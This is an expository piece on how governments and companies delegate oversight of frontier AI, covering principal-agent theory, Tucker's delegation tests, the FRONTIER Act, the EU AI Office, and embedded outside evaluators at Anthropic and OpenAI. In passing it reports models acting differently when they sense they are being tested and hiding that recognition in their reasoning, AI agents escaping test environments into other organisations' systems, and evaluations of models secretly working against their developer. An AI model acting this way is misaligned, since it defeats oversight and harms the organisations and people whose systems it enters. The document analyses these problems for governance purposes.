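# Choosing technical institutions to hold authority over AI risk, and keeping them accountable

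## What it means to delegate authority over AI risk

A body delegates authority when it gives another body the power to make certain decisions, within stated limits, and can take that power back. Legislatures do this routinely. To keep aircraft safe, for example, they set up an aviation authority with powers over manufacturers and airlines instead of inspecting engines themselves. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Somebody has to test the most capable systems, judge whether their dangers are acceptable and, in some proposals, stop a company from releasing one. The candidates include government agencies, state research institutes, industry bodies and private auditors. Most of these are technocratic, meaning their authority rests on expertise rather than election.

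### Frontier developers, their frameworks and their tests

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and one option is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a smaller model with one dangerous skill would fall below the threshold.

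A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Typically the company names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will apply once a model crosses it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that bills in Congress would make such frameworks compulsory. For now, American developers are held mainly to their own frameworks and a few state laws. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs who took evidence from the companies in 2026 found that thresholds differ from firm to firm and that each firm judges whether its own systems meet them.

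A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. Testers may set it exam questions, give it software tools and a long task, or try to talk it into breaking its rules. An evaluator is an organisation that runs these tests or examines a developer's safety practices more broadly. Results need careful reading because a model may behave differently under test. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks and varied only who the models believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised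 the person, as older ones sometimes did, so testers have a harder time spotting the effect.

### Principal and agent

Economists and political scientists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, which grants authority, and an agent, which receives it. The relation is difficult because the agent knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different goals, and the principal cannot easily observe what the agent does.

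Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies this analysis to the newer problem of using AI systems to help govern AI, drawing lessons from the law of American administrative agencies. Agencies know their fields better than the legislators who create them and the judges who review them, a gap he calls "information asymmetry". They can also depart from their public purpose because of outside influence or internal pressure, which he calls "preference divergence". A principal that needs an agent because it lacks expertise is, for the same reason, poorly equipped to supervise that agent. Legislators lose the benefit of delegating if they intervene in every technical decision, but if they never intervene, the agency may pursue its own aims.

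Suppose a legislature wants to keep off the market any model that would help an amateur build a biological weapon. Its members cannot judge this by trying the model themselves, because few of them could tell a correct laboratory protocol from a fluent but wrong one. So they fund an institute, staff it with virologists and machine-learning engineers, and ask for a report on each new model. The institute reports that the latest model gives an amateur no meaningful help.

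How much that report should reassure them depends on the quality of the institute, which they cannot see. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that the institute never raises a false alarm and catches a share *s* of the dangerous models. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9]. A skilled institute that catches nine dangerous models in ten lowers the chance from 10% to about 1.1%. A weak institute that catches three in ten lowers it only to about 7.2%. If the institute's managers have decided to please the developer and issue a clean report whatever they find, the chance stays at 10%. The legislature receives the same document in all three cases. It also cannot soon learn from experience which kind of institute it has, because a year without a biological attack would be expected with any of them.

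The same problem arises at each further step of delegation. An agency that hires a private assessor becomes a principal itself, and both depend on what the developer tells them. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so after some of their AI agents (here, programs that act on their own over many steps) escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Yet the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

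### Five separate powers

People who call for "oversight" of AI may mean any of five powers. A principal can grant these powers separately and to different bodies.

Measuring means finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In the biological example, the institute might compare how far amateurs get in planning laboratory work with and without the model's help. Setting standards means deciding how much help is too much. No experiment can settle that question, because it requires people to weigh a small chance of mass death against the model's value to legitimate biologists. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the limit. Certifying means formally declaring that a model, or a company's safety programme, meets the standard, so that customers, insurers and officials can rely on the declaration without repeating the work.

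The other two powers involve compulsion. A body that can order a change or a halt can make a developer add safeguards, delay a release or withdraw a model already in use. A body that can punish can penalize a developer after the event, usually with a fine, for breaking a rule or concealing evidence. Neither power replaces the other, because a fine may deter a careless company but doesn't stop a dangerous model that is already running, and a halt order with no penalty behind it depends on the company's willingness to comply.

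An evaluator may hold only the power to measure. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body founded in 2023. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator". AISI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which the committee pointed out does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The power to measure is therefore weaker when it depends on permission than when it is a legal right. An evaluator that depends on permission can find a serious problem and have no means of acting on it except persuasion and, where its agreements allow, publication.

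The committee would separate the powers. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Each would do the work it is suited to, and the scientists who measure a risk would not also have to defend a political judgement about it. But the regulator would have to understand AISI's tests well enough to defend an order in court, so both bodies would need some of the same expertise.

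A government can also order a halt without showing much measurement. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees and that it shut off both models for every customer to comply. According to the company, the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, which Anthropic understood to be a method of getting round the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export control authority of this kind. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export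 control directive to suspend access*. On Anthropic's account, the government used a strong power quickly and gave the company little to contest or correct. The government may have had good evidence that it could not share. This is a common difficulty with security powers, and one reason legislators may want a different body to hold the power to halt.

### Why principals delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise. Legislators are generalists, and Caputo argues that a legislature that tried to do the work of all its agencies would have to rebuild itself completely and would stop being a representative body. In AI, the necessary knowledge is also scarce and goes out of date quickly, so the principal needs continuing access to expertise rather than one round of advice before a vote.

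Speed is another reason to delegate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it on 23 July 2026, and at the end of November one of them was still rewriting it, possibly without her co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposed federal law that would block some state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An agency that already holds its powers can move faster. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This comparison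 somewhat overstates the agency's advantage, because a request for information is a much smaller act than a statute and European legislators had spent years writing the law behind it.

The remaining reason to delegate is credible commitment. A government may sincerely intend to hold back dangerous models but give way when an election approaches, a large employer complains or a foreign ally threatens retaliation. Developers who expect it to give way have less reason to prepare for a refusal. The government can make its promise believable by handing the decision to a body that ministers cannot easily overrule, which is the usual argument for letting central banks set interest rates. The European Commission faces such pressure over AI. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg, that the Commission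 may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. It adds that doing so could sharpen tensions with Washington, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

This argument for delegation is in tension with the definition of delegation. The principal must be able to withdraw the authority it grants, or it has abdicated, but a grant it can withdraw at any moment commits nobody to anything. Designers therefore look for terms that make withdrawal possible but slow or public, such as requiring a new vote in the legislature. A principal that delegates only for expertise and speed doesn't need this protection and can keep closer control of its agent.

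### How delegation fails

Incompetence means that a body cannot do the work its principal gave it. Its staff may lack the necessary skills, access or methods, and may not realize this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, and that auditors cannot examine a role their own team lacks.

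Capture occurs when a body's decisions consistently favour an interest it should check over the public purpose it was given. Bribery is the crudest route to capture, and scholars disagree about which of the others matters most. A captured body may be highly competent, and its reports may be accurate except where accuracy would harm the developer's interests.

Drift is a gradual change in what a body does that the principal did not decide on. It can come from altered priorities, lost capacity or changed circumstances, and nobody has to gain from it. For example, if an institute's best virologists leave for better-paid jobs and the remaining staff keep running the tests they know, the institute may end up guarding carefully against the dangers of three years ago instead of current ones.

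Incompetence, capture and drift call for different remedies, though the principal may see the same reassuring reports in each case. More money may fix incompetence but will not fix capture, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules will not fix drift. One failure can also lead to another. A body that loses its experts may come to rely on the developer's staff to explain the results, and that reliance is enough to cause capture.

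### Who holds the powers in December 2026

In the United States, no federal statute gives one body all five powers over frontier models. Government testers examine models before release under a voluntary regime that the president ordered in June, while developers set and apply most safety standards themselves and have now promised to use outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Some states require published safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits. State attorneys general and federal regulators are investigating alleged harms, which could lead to punishment. The executive has shown that it can force a halt through export controls, and the president's Super Intelligence Force, created in October, is considering mandatory incident reports,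 according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In the United Kingdom, AISI measures with the developers' consent, and no body has the other four powers under a statute designed for frontier AI. At the start of December the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. The European Union has gone furthest. Its legislators set the basic duties in the AI Act, and since 2 August the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). No EU body certifies a general-purpose model before release. Developers assess their own models, and Virkkunen says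 that those with very capable models must bring in outside experts to test them. The Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about the summer's incidents.

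## Deciding what to delegate and what to keep with elected government

Before a government chooses a body to oversee AI, it has to separate the questions that experts can settle by investigation from those that depend on how much danger people will accept. Most decisions about an AI model involve both kinds of question.

### Tucker's tests

The best-known tests for deciding what to delegate come from central banking. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a democracy may hand power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He is concerned with agencies that control their own policy instruments, whose leaders have secure jobs, and whose budgets do not depend on an annual vote. Many American regulators called independent do not meet all these conditions. Congress, for example, retains influence over the Securities and Exchange Commission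 by voting on its budget every year.

Credible commitment is a better reason than expertise to make an institution independent, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Officials who are not competing for short-term popularity can stick to a goal, provided that their reputations depend on achieving it. Tucker does not think expertise is enough to justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to a politician.

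Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the criteria from Tucker's book. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. the government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
4. the policy instruments are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them;
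5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency's work and the policy regime itself;
7. society can offer enough esteem to bind officials to the goal.

Interest rates are the model case for delegation. In the standard economic account, a government dislikes inflation *i* but gains when inflation exceeds what people expected, *e*, because the surprise briefly raises output. Its loss is (*a*/2)*i*² − *b*(*i* − *e*), where *a* measures how much it dislikes inflation and *b* how much it values a boom. Once employers and workers have agreed wages, *e* is fixed, and the government does best by choosing *i* = *b*/*a*. But employers and workers can predict this, so they expect *b*/*a* from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the boom. An official who does not value the boom has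 *b* = 0 and delivers zero inflation without lowering output.

Economists dispute even this case. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the argument loses its force when inflation is too low. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008 because it hurt savers, and that nobody would have trusted them not to inflate away the debt afterwards.

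Overseeing frontier AI resembles central banks' work on financial stability more than their setting of interest rates. In both, disasters are rare, the important information belongs to particular firms, and the tools are new. Money and Banking finds the Federal Reserve's work on stability harder to assess than its monetary policy, partly because Congress never stated how much resilience it wants. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist they cannot publish the state of a firm, so legislators cannot judge the supervision until a bank fails. He would have politicians decide or approve how much stress the system should withstand and leave supervisors to achieve that resilience.

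### Applying the tests to four AI tasks

**Measuring a dangerous capability.** An institute that tests models and publishes its findings does not force anyone to act. It resembles the expert adviser Tucker would use instead of an independent agency, so a legislature gives up little power by protecting it from interference. That protection is useful because a minister who has courted a developer may want to soften or delay a bad result. The main weakness is that the tests can mislead, since models can behave differently when tested. Choosing what to test also means ranking harms, such as when an institute studies biological weapons but ignores the manipulation of voters, so elected politicians can reasonably set its programme of work.

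**Judging a developer's safeguards.** Whether safeguards are good enough becomes a technical question only after someone has decided how good they must be. If the standard is that a team of specialists must fail to extract a forbidden laboratory protocol in 200 hours of trying, two competent assessors should usually agree on whether the safeguards meet it. But if the standard is that safeguards must be "adequate", each assessor has to decide what that means, and so makes a value choice that nobody voted to give them.

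**Setting the acceptable level of risk.** Elected government should keep this decision because people disagree about the limit, and the gains and dangers fall on different people. A pandemic caused with a model's help, for example, would reach many who never used the model. Tucker would leave tax and social security with politicians for similar reasons, since those decisions depend on distribution and values. A government may well be tempted to relax its limit under pressure, but Tucker points out that most of government has trouble keeping its commitments, and he doesn't treat that as enough reason to delegate.

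**Halting a release.** The commitment problem is most acute in decisions to halt a release, because the pressure to give way peaks when a popular product is about to launch. But a long halt can ruin a company and cut off its customers, and Tucker would not let an independent agency impose even ruinous fines. Under one workable division, an independent body could order a short halt when its measurements cross a limit set by the legislature, and a minister would have to extend or cancel the halt publicly. Tucker's design rules allow such an override if the statute provides for it and ministers disclose its use.

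Tucker did not devise his criteria for frontier AI, and several of the entries below are open to dispute.

| Tucker's test | Measuring a capability | Judging safeguards | Setting acceptable risk | Halting a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goal | Yes | Yes, given a precise standard | No, choosing the goal is the task | Yes, given a preset limit |
| Stable preferences | Yes for mass-casualty weapons | Yes for mass-casualty weapons | No | Partly, since users may object |
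| Commitment problem | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strongest |
| Working tools, outside experts | Partly | Partly | No, evidence cannot settle it | Yes, unless copies are already public |
| No big value choices | Mostly | Only with a precise standard | No | Only for short halts |
| Legislative oversight | Yes, through repeat tests | Partly, as much is confidential | Yes, if legislators decide | Yes, if orders are public |
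| Esteem binds officials | Yes, through scientific reputation | Partly | Weakly | Partly, as nobody sees the disaster avoided |
| **Result** | **Delegate** | **Delegate against a fixed standard** | **Keep** | **Share** |

American legislators have proposed keeping the power to halt AI models closer to elected government. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by another route, so a directive like the one against Anthropic in June would have to follow this procedure if officials based it on such a risk. These terms make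 the power easier to contest, but they don't solve the commitment problem, because the president can dismiss the Secretary. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The hard case: benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The bill treats the acceptable level of risk differently. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed private assessors to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's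 control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

There is a good case for weighing benefits as well as risks. Regulators approve medicines with dangerous side effects for similar reasons, and a rule based only on risks would keep useful models off the market. Fathom praises the bill for holding companies and assessors to one public standard while letting competing assessors improve their methods.

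The rule is difficult to apply because the result can depend on the value an assessor places on a life. Suppose everyone agrees a model will bring $10 billion in benefits over a year and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. An assessor who values a life at $5 million puts the risk at $5 billion and passes the model, while one who values a life at $15 million puts it at $15 billion and fails the model.

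In general, the model passes if *B* > *p* × *N* × *v*, where *B* is the benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe, *N* the number of deaths and *v* the value placed on each death. *B*, *p* and *N* can be measured or forecast, though today's estimates may be poor. No experiment can determine *v*, whether a million deaths at once are worse than a thousand disasters that kill a thousand people each, or whether a developer's profits count as benefits. If honest estimates of *p* run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected toll from a catastrophe that would kill a million people runs from 100 to 10,000 deaths, and somebody also has to decide which end of that range to act on.

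The definition also sets no upper limit on risk. If each life is valued at $5 million, a model with $1 trillion in expected benefits would pass with up to 200,000 expected deaths, equivalent to a one-in-five chance of killing a million people. Once the benefits exceed the risk, the definition doesn't require reducing the risk further, even if a cheap safeguard would halve it.

Congress would leave these choices to others. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for assessments and approve each assessor's methods, and could perhaps use these powers to prescribe the weights. Otherwise, each assessor would choose its own weights and apply the same wording of Fathom's single standard differently.

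### How a legislature could fix the choice in advance

The most direct remedy is for legislators to specify in the statute the value of a life, whose benefits count, and which estimate to use when experts disagree. Assessors would publish their calculations, and anyone could check them. Legislators may dislike publicly putting a price on a life, but under the present definition an assessor has to do it for them, perhaps without disclosing the figure.

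A legislature could instead cap the probability of a catastrophe. Money and Banking credits Tucker with a similar idea for finance, in which legislators would limit the expected frequency of crises on the scale of 2008. For AI, they might require that the chance of frontier models causing a catastrophe stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The cap would have to cover the whole industry, because the risks from separate models add up. Twenty models that each carried a 1-in-10,000 risk would together carry a risk of about 1 in 500, so to stay under the cap, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 200,000.

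Proving that a model meets such a limit is much harder than setting one. If a safeguard withstands *n* independent attacks without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 200,000 would therefore take some 600,000 attacks without a failure. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had tried and would not give the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

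Legislators could write a more testable rule by regulating a capability. They might forbid releasing any model that doubles an amateur's success rate at a named laboratory task, unless specified safeguards are in place. Assessors can measure that effect in an experiment. But the result is less directly related to deaths, and the task may go out of date, so the technical body would need authority to revise the test while the legislature kept control of the limit.

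The legislature will need a way to correct whichever rule it chooses. Tucker observes that American laws are hard to pass and then hard to change or repeal. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft was split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. A statute could guarantee a vote on a revised limit every two years, with the technical body reporting beforehand on the old limit's costs and the harm it had prevented. Lau and colleagues describe a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that includes broader incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but they mention no new definition of acceptable risk.

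### The objection that AI risk is not a technical matter

Some critics think that this sorting leaves too much to engineers, because the harm a model does depends on the setting in which people use it. Whether instructions for a pathogen lead to an epidemic, for example, depends on who can buy synthetic DNA, how closely laboratories watch their staff and how quickly hospitals notice an outbreak. Machine-learning specialists will tend to look for the danger in the model and fix it there, because models are what they know how to test. They may then lower the measured hazard without much reducing the harm. Another objection is that experts who decide how much danger other people should bear are making a political decision, and nobody can vote them out.

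In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) support delegation, proposing that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. But they concede that many, if not most, of the rules AI needs are "not technocratic in nature" and involve "deeply value-laden choices". Clark works at Anthropic, which such rules could govern.

One answer is to delegate only the means. The government sets the outcome, and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. Economists make the same distinction for central banks, which choose their instruments but not their goals.

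This answer works well when the government can count the outcome. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, the outcome is how often a system approves fraudulent transactions, and the government can check whether a regulator has reduced it. But they would also allow outcomes stated as principles, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving vehicles. The private regulator then has to decide what is reasonable, just as an assessor under the FRONTIER Act has to decide which considerations outweigh others. Counting also helps little with catastrophes, because the first failure anyone can count may be the disaster itself.

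Choosing how to meet a goal can involve value judgments too. A test strict enough to catch nearly every dangerous model will also delay some safe ones, and somebody has to decide how many safe models to delay for each dangerous one caught. Legislators can make that decision if the technical body first shows them the error rates at several possible cut-offs.

The point about social setting is strongest for harms such as discrimination in hiring, where people disagree about the goal and the result depends on each employer. It is weaker for weapons that could cause mass death, which almost everyone wants to prevent. Even there, it is a reason to appoint public-health and security specialists alongside the engineers, and to let the body recommend measures other than changes to the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

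### Limits in American law

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. The doctrine is weak in practice. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let agencies make binding rules if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and 1935 is the only year it has struck down grants of power to agencies for lacking one. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) it upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's duty to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health". Tucker lists that phrase as an example of a vague objective. A grant can therefore be lawful and still fail his tests, and he would like the doctrine revived for independent agencies only. Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's balancing rule as a guide for the Commerce Department, though a grant to private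 assessors raises separate constitutional questions.

Courts also decide what Congress's statutes mean. For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to an agency's experience. Under the ruling, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by authorising it to define a term. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned soundly.

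If the Commerce Department ruled that "anticipated benefits" exclude a developer's own profits, a developer might sue. Before 2024, the department would probably have won if its reading was reasonable. Now a judge would decide what the phrase means unless Congress had left the definition to the department, which the bill does not expressly do. The department would have a stronger position if it had halted a particular model on evidence of imminent danger, because under the bill courts can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

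If Congress leaves a value choice vague, judges may therefore end up making it, and voters cannot remove them either. Tucker notes that British judges insist on deciding points of law, but Parliament can legislate easily. He suggested that American judges may have deferred to agencies because Congress finds it hard to legislate. Since *Loper Bright*, American judges have also decided points of law, but Congress cannot readily correct them. Drafters can reduce the risk by writing the limit into the statute, or by stating plainly that the department may set it and within what bounds.

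## Outside evaluators invited by AI companies

An AI company can bring in an outside evaluator without waiting for legislation. It chooses the evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator may examine, and decides what to do about the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives that company's reasons for inviting outsiders: they can confirm its safety claims, notice what its own staff have missed, and make risks more visible to the public. The evaluator answers to the company it examines, and the public is not a party to the agreement. The evaluator usually has only the power to measure, and needs the company's permission to do so.

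### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump called it morally binding, though it creates no new legal requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, each company promises four layers of control:

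1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and break-ins to other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

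An outside evaluator reports to the company's directors. The directors have the authority to make managers act, but they also have a duty to the business, which may lose a great deal if a release is delayed.

According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord contains no penalties, government certification or role for a supervising agency, and it does not specify what an auditor must test. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Until they do, a company could keep its promise with either a six-month inquiry into everything it does or a short review of one set of tests.

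The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they will learn less from that about how much the auditor may see. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably apply.

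### The promises of September and the fight over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with continuing access to internal systems and staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

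In private, both companies were asking for much more control. As late as 5 October, they wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having company employees watch evaluators as they worked and barring an evaluator's embedded staff from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

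The effect of such a clause depends on what counts as confidential. Suppose an assessor finds that a company's training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. A description of the method may be valuable to a competitor, but it is also the evidence for the finding. If the company removes it, readers cannot evaluate the finding.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

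### Anthropic's terms

Under a programme Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Evaluators must be competent and independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*), and Anthropic decides who meets those conditions.

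Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR in interviews as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority that can give the bank orders.

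METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore block publication of an outside opinion on one of the gravest dangers its models may pose. According to Reuters, Anthropic has announced that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review. This arrangement lets Anthropic learn whether a new partner can keep secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending the company during the review.

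### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, whose assignments differ a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company's and the assessors' announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
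| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some lessons |

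The assessors can see some unreleased models and versions of models saved during training, along with selected training data, test results and monitoring records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

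Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. It may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

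This rule keeps office rumours out of the reports, but it also makes whistleblowing difficult. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning. She effectively cannot do so without OpenAI finding out, and Apollo can publish her claim only if a document records the warning or OpenAI confirms it.

What METR may examine depends on the company that invites it. At Anthropic, METR may assess the company's practices generally, while at OpenAI it may choose its own priorities only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi notes that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

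No federal law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep its assessors. Apollo's and Transluce's placements end after a few months, and OpenAI must agree to any renewal. Reuters mentions no end date for METR's placement at Anthropic, but METR's staff work there on company computers, so Anthropic could in practice end the placement by revoking their access. An assessor can also leave, but it then loses access to the systems it was examining.

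### The companies' reply to critics

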